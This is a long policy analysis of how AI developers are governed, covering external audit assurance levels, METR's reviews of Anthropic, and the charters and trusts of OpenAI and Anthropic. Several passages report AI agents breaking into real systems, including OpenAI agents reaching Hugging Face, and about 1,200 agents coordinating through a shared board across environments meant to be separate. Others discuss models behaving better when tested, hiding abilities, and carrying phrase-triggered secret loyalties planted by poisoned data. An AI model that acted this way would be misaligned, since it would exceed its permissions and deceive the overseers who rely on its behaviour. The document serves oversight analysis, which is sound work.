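Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. Anthropic's draft would have replaced several state laws with a federal one that was hard to use against Anthropic, and it would have cost the company's small competitors little. Safety advocates and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of serving itself, but Sacks thinks its rules would be too strict, while the advocates found its draft too weak. The leak of the draft helped, because Anthropic promised changes within days.

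The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York can miss developers that matter a great deal for concentrated power. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. It would then avoid the fullest duties in both states unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. A compute test, like the EU's or New York's original one for large developers, is better suited to covering such a laboratory. A law could still protect start-ups if it applied the full duties to any developer that exceeds either a revenue threshold or a high compute threshold.

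## What external audits of AI companies can and cannot establish

In an external audit, someone independent of the company examines its confidential material and reports which of the company's claims that material supports. Even if a law requires a developer to publish its safety tests, readers can't tell from them whether the developer ran the tests properly or left out the worst results. Outsiders can use a released model, but they can't see the training data, the models that the company keeps for itself or the discussions that led to a release. The company has good reasons not to publish some of this material, because it would help criminals or rivals.

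Preparing for an external audit can help even an honest company find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August its staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, when they found a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this batch contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It is much harder for an auditor to find something that a company is trying to hide.

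### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word, while at the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be lying.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can support | Rough cost |
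|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | The system has no glaring faults, provided the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of the main systems, samples of training data and logs, interviews with staff | The company does what it says in the areas examined, provided it isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
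| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant records, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to its commitments, even if it has strong reasons to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

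Cost estimates for audits are rough, but the amounts are small for a leading developer. Five million dollars a year would be about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025. The greater obstacles are technical. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved and AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment in the necessary tools began soon.

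They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a developer has many models at once. An auditor could correctly find that the public version of a model is safe while the company's researchers use a version with fewer safeguards. A correct finding can also go out of date within days if the company connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

### Testing a claim that a model has no secret loyalty

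A secret loyalty in an AI model could help one person seize power. Suppose a developer claims that its new model has none. An AAL-1 auditor could ask the model thousands of questions and check whether it favours anyone. This might expose a crude loyalty, such as a habit of consulting one person's opinions. It would probably miss a loyalty that stays hidden until someone types a secret phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word phrases, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have a one in ten billion chance of finding the right one. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, outside tests also mostly missed narrow loyalties.

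Screening the training data worked better in those experiments, and an AAL-2 auditor would see some of it. Imagine that an insider has hidden 500 poisoned examples among a billion, and the auditor checks a random million. Each poisoned example has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Even if a sample contained evidence of a model's hidden loyalty, the auditor would still have to recognise it. If the company chose the sample and wanted to hide the loyalty, the chance of finding it could be zero. However, an AAL-2 auditor could check that the model being examined is the one customers use, and ask staff which people can alter it.

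At AAL-3 the auditor would have all the training data and could follow the model through each stage of development. Records of computing use would reveal a large undisclosed training run. But planting a loyalty in a finished model might take very little computing, so the run could fall below the size the auditor was watching for. The auditor would need to compare the weights before and after each approved change. Executives who controlled the monitoring equipment might still be able to falsify the records.

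AAL-4 is supposed to deal with that possibility. Several independently chosen teams would check the chips themselves and use records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, so they could detect even fairly small hidden training runs. But the records would begin only when the audit did. If an older model already had a secret loyalty and helped to train the new one, it might pass the loyalty on while every record looked normal. Nobody has a reliable way to prove from the weights alone that a model has no hidden disposition. Even the strongest audit could therefore show that nobody had tampered with the model during the period it covered, but not that the model had no secret loyalty.

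### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, and unlikely to have severe faults that its tests missed. It also expects its monitoring to prevent much of the harm if either judgment is wrong.

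In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Because models' abilities are improving quickly, a similar argument might fail for the next model even if Anthropic's safety work got no worse.

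Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic included only in its internal version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned that the public version was too reassuring about monitoring, which they could not have discovered themselves. But they can't examine the examples to judge how serious the weakness is.

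METR could not verify that this document was accurate and complete. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a dangerous incident or decided not to mention it, the reviewers had no separate records in which to find it.

This review falls just short of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first audits at that level. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted material, written answers to the reviewers' questions and interviews with staff. The October reviewers looked at how the company used models internally, so they considered a wider range of dangers than an ordinary AAL-1 audit would, but they had less evidence.

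### Access after an incident

METR got a different kind of access at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text. A summary with the same title by the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used a shared message board. This would be hard to reconstruct without the company's internal records.

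The investigation belongs at about AAL-1, although its access to records was closer to AAL-2. It lasted only six days and dealt mostly with one week, which OpenAI had defined as the relevant period. The investigators could explain a known incident, but they had little chance of finding an unreported one in that time.

### Deeper access and more redactions

In mid-October Anthropic began giving a METR team roughly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received equipment and desks at Anthropic's offices. The October review came out a few days later, but METR had agreed to do it under the older, more restrictive terms.

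METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that evidence auditors gain through deeper access may not reach the public. The evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and to describe important ones in general terms, though some were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

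Anthropic had made no redactions to the October review, which relied on much less evidence. An auditor who sees more confidential evidence will usually have to withhold more of it, so the conclusion may be more reliable but harder for the public to check. This is a serious problem here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. Two competent auditors might have reached different conclusions from the same files.

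One remedy would be to give the unredacted audit to a second group, such as a regulator's technical staff. Brundage and colleagues propose this for AAL-3, where an oversight body could also inspect the auditor's work.

### Who chooses the auditor and who may publish

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was talking to several more organisations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but the company being audited wrote them and decides who meets them.

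In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit, for example, would normally have a conflict of interest. The objection is reasonable but hard to act on quickly, because few people understand frontier models and many of those people know each other. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that its staff can disagree with their friends, but they don't show what METR would do if a harsh finding might cost the company billions of dollars.

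Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, its first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer examination. Six evaluators spending one minute on each would need almost 13 working years. Anthropic used Claude to read them. Auditors will probably have to use AI too, but they could not safely rely on a company's model to search for evidence that the same model has a secret loyalty. A model from another developer would be better.

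The right to publish audit findings has improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of the October review, although it didn't. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the new terms the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can still require some redactions. A veto can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it, because readers never learn about the reviews it stopped.

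METR tried a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. None of the four could block METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the risk that AI agents inside these companies will escape their control. This made it harder for any one company to shape the result. But taking part was voluntary, and METR said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

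### What happens after a bad finding

So far, critical findings have mostly led to better documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work. METR's main objection was that a model may notice it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic revised the document, and METR reviewed the new version. In May, a separate review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. METR expected the company to change the public version of its report too.

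These corrections give later readers a better account of the risk, but METR had no power to make Anthropic delay a model until the company fixed the argument.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding appeared in November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. Anthropic also writes the threshold and had updated it since its previous risk report, so an auditor can't use it to hold the company to a fixed standard.

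Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Expelling its evaluators after a bad report would cause the company some embarrassment and might lose it customers who value safety. That deterrent would be weakest when the company had the most to hide. Illinois's requirement for annual audits from 2028 will at least make it harder for large developers to stop audits altogether.

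Customers and insurers could also act on a bad report, though they have little influence over a company that keeps its best models for its own research. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts and treating an unjustified refusal to provide access as evidence against the company. Financial auditors already do something similar when a client withholds records.

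### Licensing private verifiers

Some supporters of audits want the government to license auditing organisations. Officials would set minimum standards for skill and independence, and developers would have to hire a licensed auditor. An auditor that did careless or dishonest work could lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's November plan both provide for licensed evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues support a similar division of work, with private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or adapt quickly enough to do all the audits themselves. They also argue that private auditors would prevent a single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. But they think audits could become a show of compliance without public supervision, so they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected the auditors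 of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

Financial auditing shows why auditors need supervision. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both collapsed after their auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an auditor is at risk when most of its income comes from a few large clients. That could easily happen in AI because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

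A licence alone would not remove this pressure. Suppose there are five licensed auditors, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of overlooking a certain fault. If the company had to use one chosen at random, the fault would escape notice 30 percent of the time. If it could privately consult all five and publish the most favourable report, the chance would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A company that chooses its own auditor can usually get the answer it wants, even if all the candidates are equally competent and honest, because it can pick the one whose judgment is most favorable. Brundage and colleagues propose discouraging this through standard contracts, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. A stronger remedy would have a public body choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all large developers.

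Cotra (2026), who took part in the investigation at OpenAI and sees value in outside verification, thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An accountant can check a company's accounts against established rules, but AI companies make few standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the government licensed auditors now, it might give official approval to tests that don't work. That is a good reason to start with claims that auditors can check, such as whether a company ran a promised test or who has access to its weights, and to leave broad certificates of safety until later.

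Licensing auditors would partly meet Gyges's objection, because it could give them legal rights that the developer could not cancel. It would also give officials power over them. Officials could threaten the licence of an auditor that criticised a company the government favoured or revealed too much about a military contract. The law could protect auditors by requiring officials to publish their reasons for withdrawing a licence and by letting the auditor appeal to a court.

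The public would also need to understand how little assurance some audits provide. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which people assume that an audit guarantees there was no fraud. The same could happen with AI audits. "METR agrees that the risk is low" sounds like the result of a thorough inspection, but in October it was a best guess by three people who had read the company's own account.

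### Safety practices and the chain of command

Most audits of AI companies check whether a model might do something its developer didn't intend, or whether a criminal could misuse it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harm from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They deliberately leave out risks from AI's wider effects on society, although they don't oppose separate audits of those risks.

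This scheme does not clearly cover secret loyalties. If a rogue engineer planted one, the audit of information security should cover it. But if the company's leaders ordered it, the model would be behaving as they intended, and they would also supply the auditor's documents. The scheme is even less suited to openly obedient AI, because a model that follows every order from a head of state might pass all its safety tests.

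Anthropic addresses a related danger in the section that METR reviewed in October, under the claim that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". According to the table of contents, this claim gets at most about a page, while unknown, accidental misalignment gets about 12. A short argument can be correct, but the difference suggests that most of the effort went into accidental misalignment.

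An audit could examine the chain of command, including who can change a model's instructions, who can use versions without safeguards, and whether one executive can approve both a model's training and its release. Staff interviews and access records would answer many of these questions at AAL-2, without any advance in interpreting a model's weights. The auditor could also check whether a government contract requires a model to obey one official personally.

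An external audit would let more people know who controls a company's AI, but it would not give them any of that control. If an auditor discovered that a chief executive could secretly redirect every model the company owned, the chief executive would keep that power until a board, a court or a government took it away.

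## How far company charters and trusts restrain AI developers

A company can also bind itself without waiting for an auditor or a government. Its charter can name a purpose besides profit, and its founders can let an outside body choose the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this in different ways, while Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary company.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

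Directors of an ordinary company mainly have to serve its shareholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

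In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken his suitability into account.

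Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to give up some profit, but it does little to compel those who don't. Directors must balance profit against public benefit, but the law sets no minimum for the public's share, and a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than a profit. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, also lets only shareholders sue over this balance, not users or people harmed by the company's AI. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own shares worth $2 million, or 2 percent of the company if that is less. There are few precedents, since the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

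### Who holds the formal powers

OpenAI and Anthropic each added a body that can choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns about 26 percent of OpenAI but appoints the whole board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out most of the Foundation's powers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

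| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders normally choose three | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board | Alphabet |
| Block a sale of the company | The Foundation | The board, or the founders in a shareholder vote | Alphabet |
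| Change the mission | The company, if the Foundation consents after giving California 21 days' notice | The board and shareholders together, so the founders can block it | Alphabet |

Alphabet is a conventional for-profit corporation, so nobody outside it has a special right to defend Google DeepMind's mission. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry extra votes.

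For its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic created a special share for its seven founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though they own only about a tenth of the company. Public shareholders can't normally change the result of any vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree, however, the special share follows the vote of the ordinary shares. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders now normally choose all three.

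The Trust has a weaker majority on the board than it seems, because it fully controls only three of the seven seats. For its fourth seat, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or its removal of a director without cause, and refer the matter to a vote of employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. In a serious dispute, employees could therefore decide who has the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but that the Trust will run the company once enough founders leave.

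An empty seat weakened it further. In October 2026 the Trust had filled three of its four seats on the board, so its directors only matched the other three in number. As loops notes, the charter then in force let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie. He would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would have left him in office anyway.

Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they have other ways to apply pressure. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The listing made Anthropic less dependent on such funding, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the money it kept at about $117 billion. But Mowshowitz estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, so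 it will still need very high revenue or more outside money.

### What held at OpenAI and what gave way

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not have to prove in court that it had the power to do this. Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. The crisis therefore tested whether a board could remove a chief executive, but it was a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model.

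The investors had no votes on that board, but they and the staff won because the company needed their money and labour, which the charter could not replace.

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation so that it could raise more capital. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants, with little real control over the business. But OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, but only after OpenAI made about twenty commitments.

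| Formal power or limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The board's right to dismiss the chief executive | The board used it in 2023, but staff and investors forced a reversal |
| The non-profit's right to appoint the company's directors | It survived the restructuring |
| The non-profit's right to remove them | It survived, but the non-profit is no longer the only body that can do so, as Not For Private Gain points out |
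| The cap on investors' profits | OpenAI abolished it |
| The mission's priority over profit | It survived in full only for safety and security decisions |
| The states' supervision of the charity | The attorneys general used it to win the commitments |

The most effective check on OpenAI came from officials who did not work for it, own its shares or need its products. Even they settled for less than full control by the non-profit. They had the most leverage before the deal, when they could threaten to block it.

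### The first year of the new arrangement

The memorandum requires the directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

The committee has used this power. In testimony during Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter said it had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance. This is the best available evidence that an internal body at a leading developer can slow a release, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or what the company lost because of them.

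Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, doubts that the committee can do much more. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that they had staff for overseeing the company. On June 27, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's responders noticed suspicious activity and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee, whose power to halt a model is of little use if it learns of the danger too late.

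The two boards also have nearly the same members. Someone who sits on both is supposed to supervise the company for the Foundation while helping to run it. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition in September, about a month before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

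The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly forty times its grants for the year. Directors must disregard that loss under the safety rule, but Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

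OpenAI may list its shares too. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A listing would not automatically give new investors control, because with some exceptions the company needs the Foundation's consent to create shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board may choose to give up its special shares, though. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change that would remove its right to appoint directors. It does not let the attorney general veto the change, but the attorney general could go to court.

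### Comparing missions with conduct

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) asks whether AI companies' legal structures affect what they do. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, describes the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and compares each company's stated mission with its conduct. The three companies make similar promises under different legal forms, and OpenAI has changed its own form from a non-profit to a company with capped profits to a public benefit corporation. If structure had a strong effect, the companies' behaviour should differ with their legal form.

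Lévesque finds that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", putting money ahead of mission when the two conflict. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces even a mission-driven company to keep attracting investors. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Money doesn't seem to win every time. Anthropic gave up military business by insisting on limits to how Claude could be used, and an OpenAI committee delayed two models. But these examples don't show that the companies' governance structures work. Both companies are public benefit corporations, yet OpenAI quickly signed a Pentagon contract of its own. The difference probably has more to do with the people in charge than with the legal form.

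Three companies are too few to separate those causes. The 2023 crisis shows that a board can have clear legal power and still be unable to make its decision last, but one crisis is not enough to estimate how often that will happen. Successes are also harder to see than failures. A director who privately talks an executive out of a release leaves no public record, and Kolter's two delays became known only because of a lawsuit.

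Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' missions further, but also to give outsiders new ways to enforce those missions. The announcement of the study, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), mentions shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. For instance, if a company told investors that it tested every model in a certain way and then secretly stopped, it might face a lawsuit for misleading them. That could discourage false promises, but a company can avoid the risk by promising less. Activist shareholders at Anthropic can ask awkward questions and attract publicity, but they can't outvote the founders.

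### Seats and votes for workers, users and the public

Other proposals would change who sits on the board. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* points to Germany, where workers' representatives sit on company boards, and to Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology firm that gave employees shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones when it went public in 2021. Anthropic's employees vote only on a few matters, such as the disputed Trust seat.

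Workers understand the technology and may spot a danger early, but many also own shares and want the price to rise. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff backed the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board, so giving employees board seats might have made him harder to remove.

New seats also change the balance between the existing groups. If Anthropic added two directors for workers and one for the public to its present seven, the Trust's four directors would no longer be a majority. They would need votes from two of the new directors to win, and the founders' three directors would need votes from all three. Anyone designing such a board would have to decide whose power the new members were meant to reduce.

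Users can't all follow a developer's decisions closely enough to vote on them. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a council of experts and ordinary people who serve in rotation, like Belgium's permanent citizens' council. The council could hold a board seat or have a contract with the company, like the board that reviews Meta's content decisions. Juries could judge test results when experts disagree about what harm is acceptable. A council would give the public some influence, but if its advice were not binding, executives could ignore it whenever it was expensive to follow.

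Users can also own a company outright. Visa began as a cooperative of the banks that used its payment network, which helped competing banks trust it. It later passed to investors. A frontier developer would find it difficult to operate as a cooperative because its members would have to pay for the compute.

An independent organisation could also hold a golden share, which would let it block specific breaches of the company's mission. Unlike a government-held golden share, this would give officials no extra power. Alternatively, a permanent trust could control the company by holding all its voting shares, as one does at the clothing company Patagonia. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that such trusts usually need a company with positive cash flow, make investors wary, and are hard to introduce once powerful shareholders have something to lose.

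### What insiders can do that regulators can't

If researchers discovered that a new model hides some of its abilities during tests, OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release the same day. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and can't order them to stop. A board can also ask about matters that regulators may not know about, such as models the company never intends to sell or who may change a model's instructions.

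However, the body with formal power is often not directly involved in such decisions. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy and has influence mainly by choosing directors. At OpenAI, Altman or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release unless the committee intervenes. A chief executive who wanted a private version of a model without safeguards would probably not bring the request to the board.

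The founders also design these limits and choose many of the people who apply them. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, who now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Even with every seat filled, there would be only 17 trustees, founders and directors, counting once the two founders who are also directors. This structure can stop one person from controlling Anthropic, but it gives the public no control.

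Making the trustees more independent has its own risk. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, objects that directors who serve a mission answer to nobody. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had self-appointing directors of this kind after Unilever bought it in 2000, and Fried calls the result a spectacular failure. The Collective Intelligence Project offers Novo Nordisk and Bosch, successful European companies with non-profit owners, as more encouraging examples. Companies that make products such as insulin and ice cream have little chance to seize power, so these cases are better evidence about whether a mission can survive in business than about whether trustees can restrain an AI developer.

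Outsiders have more means of enforcing OpenAI's limits than Anthropic's. California can sue OpenAI over their memorandum, which neither side can end alone. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has the same supervisory role. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs its Trust. It could sign a similar contract with a state without changing who appoints its directors. The state could then sue if the founders tried to weaken the Trust, but state officials would gain some power over the company.
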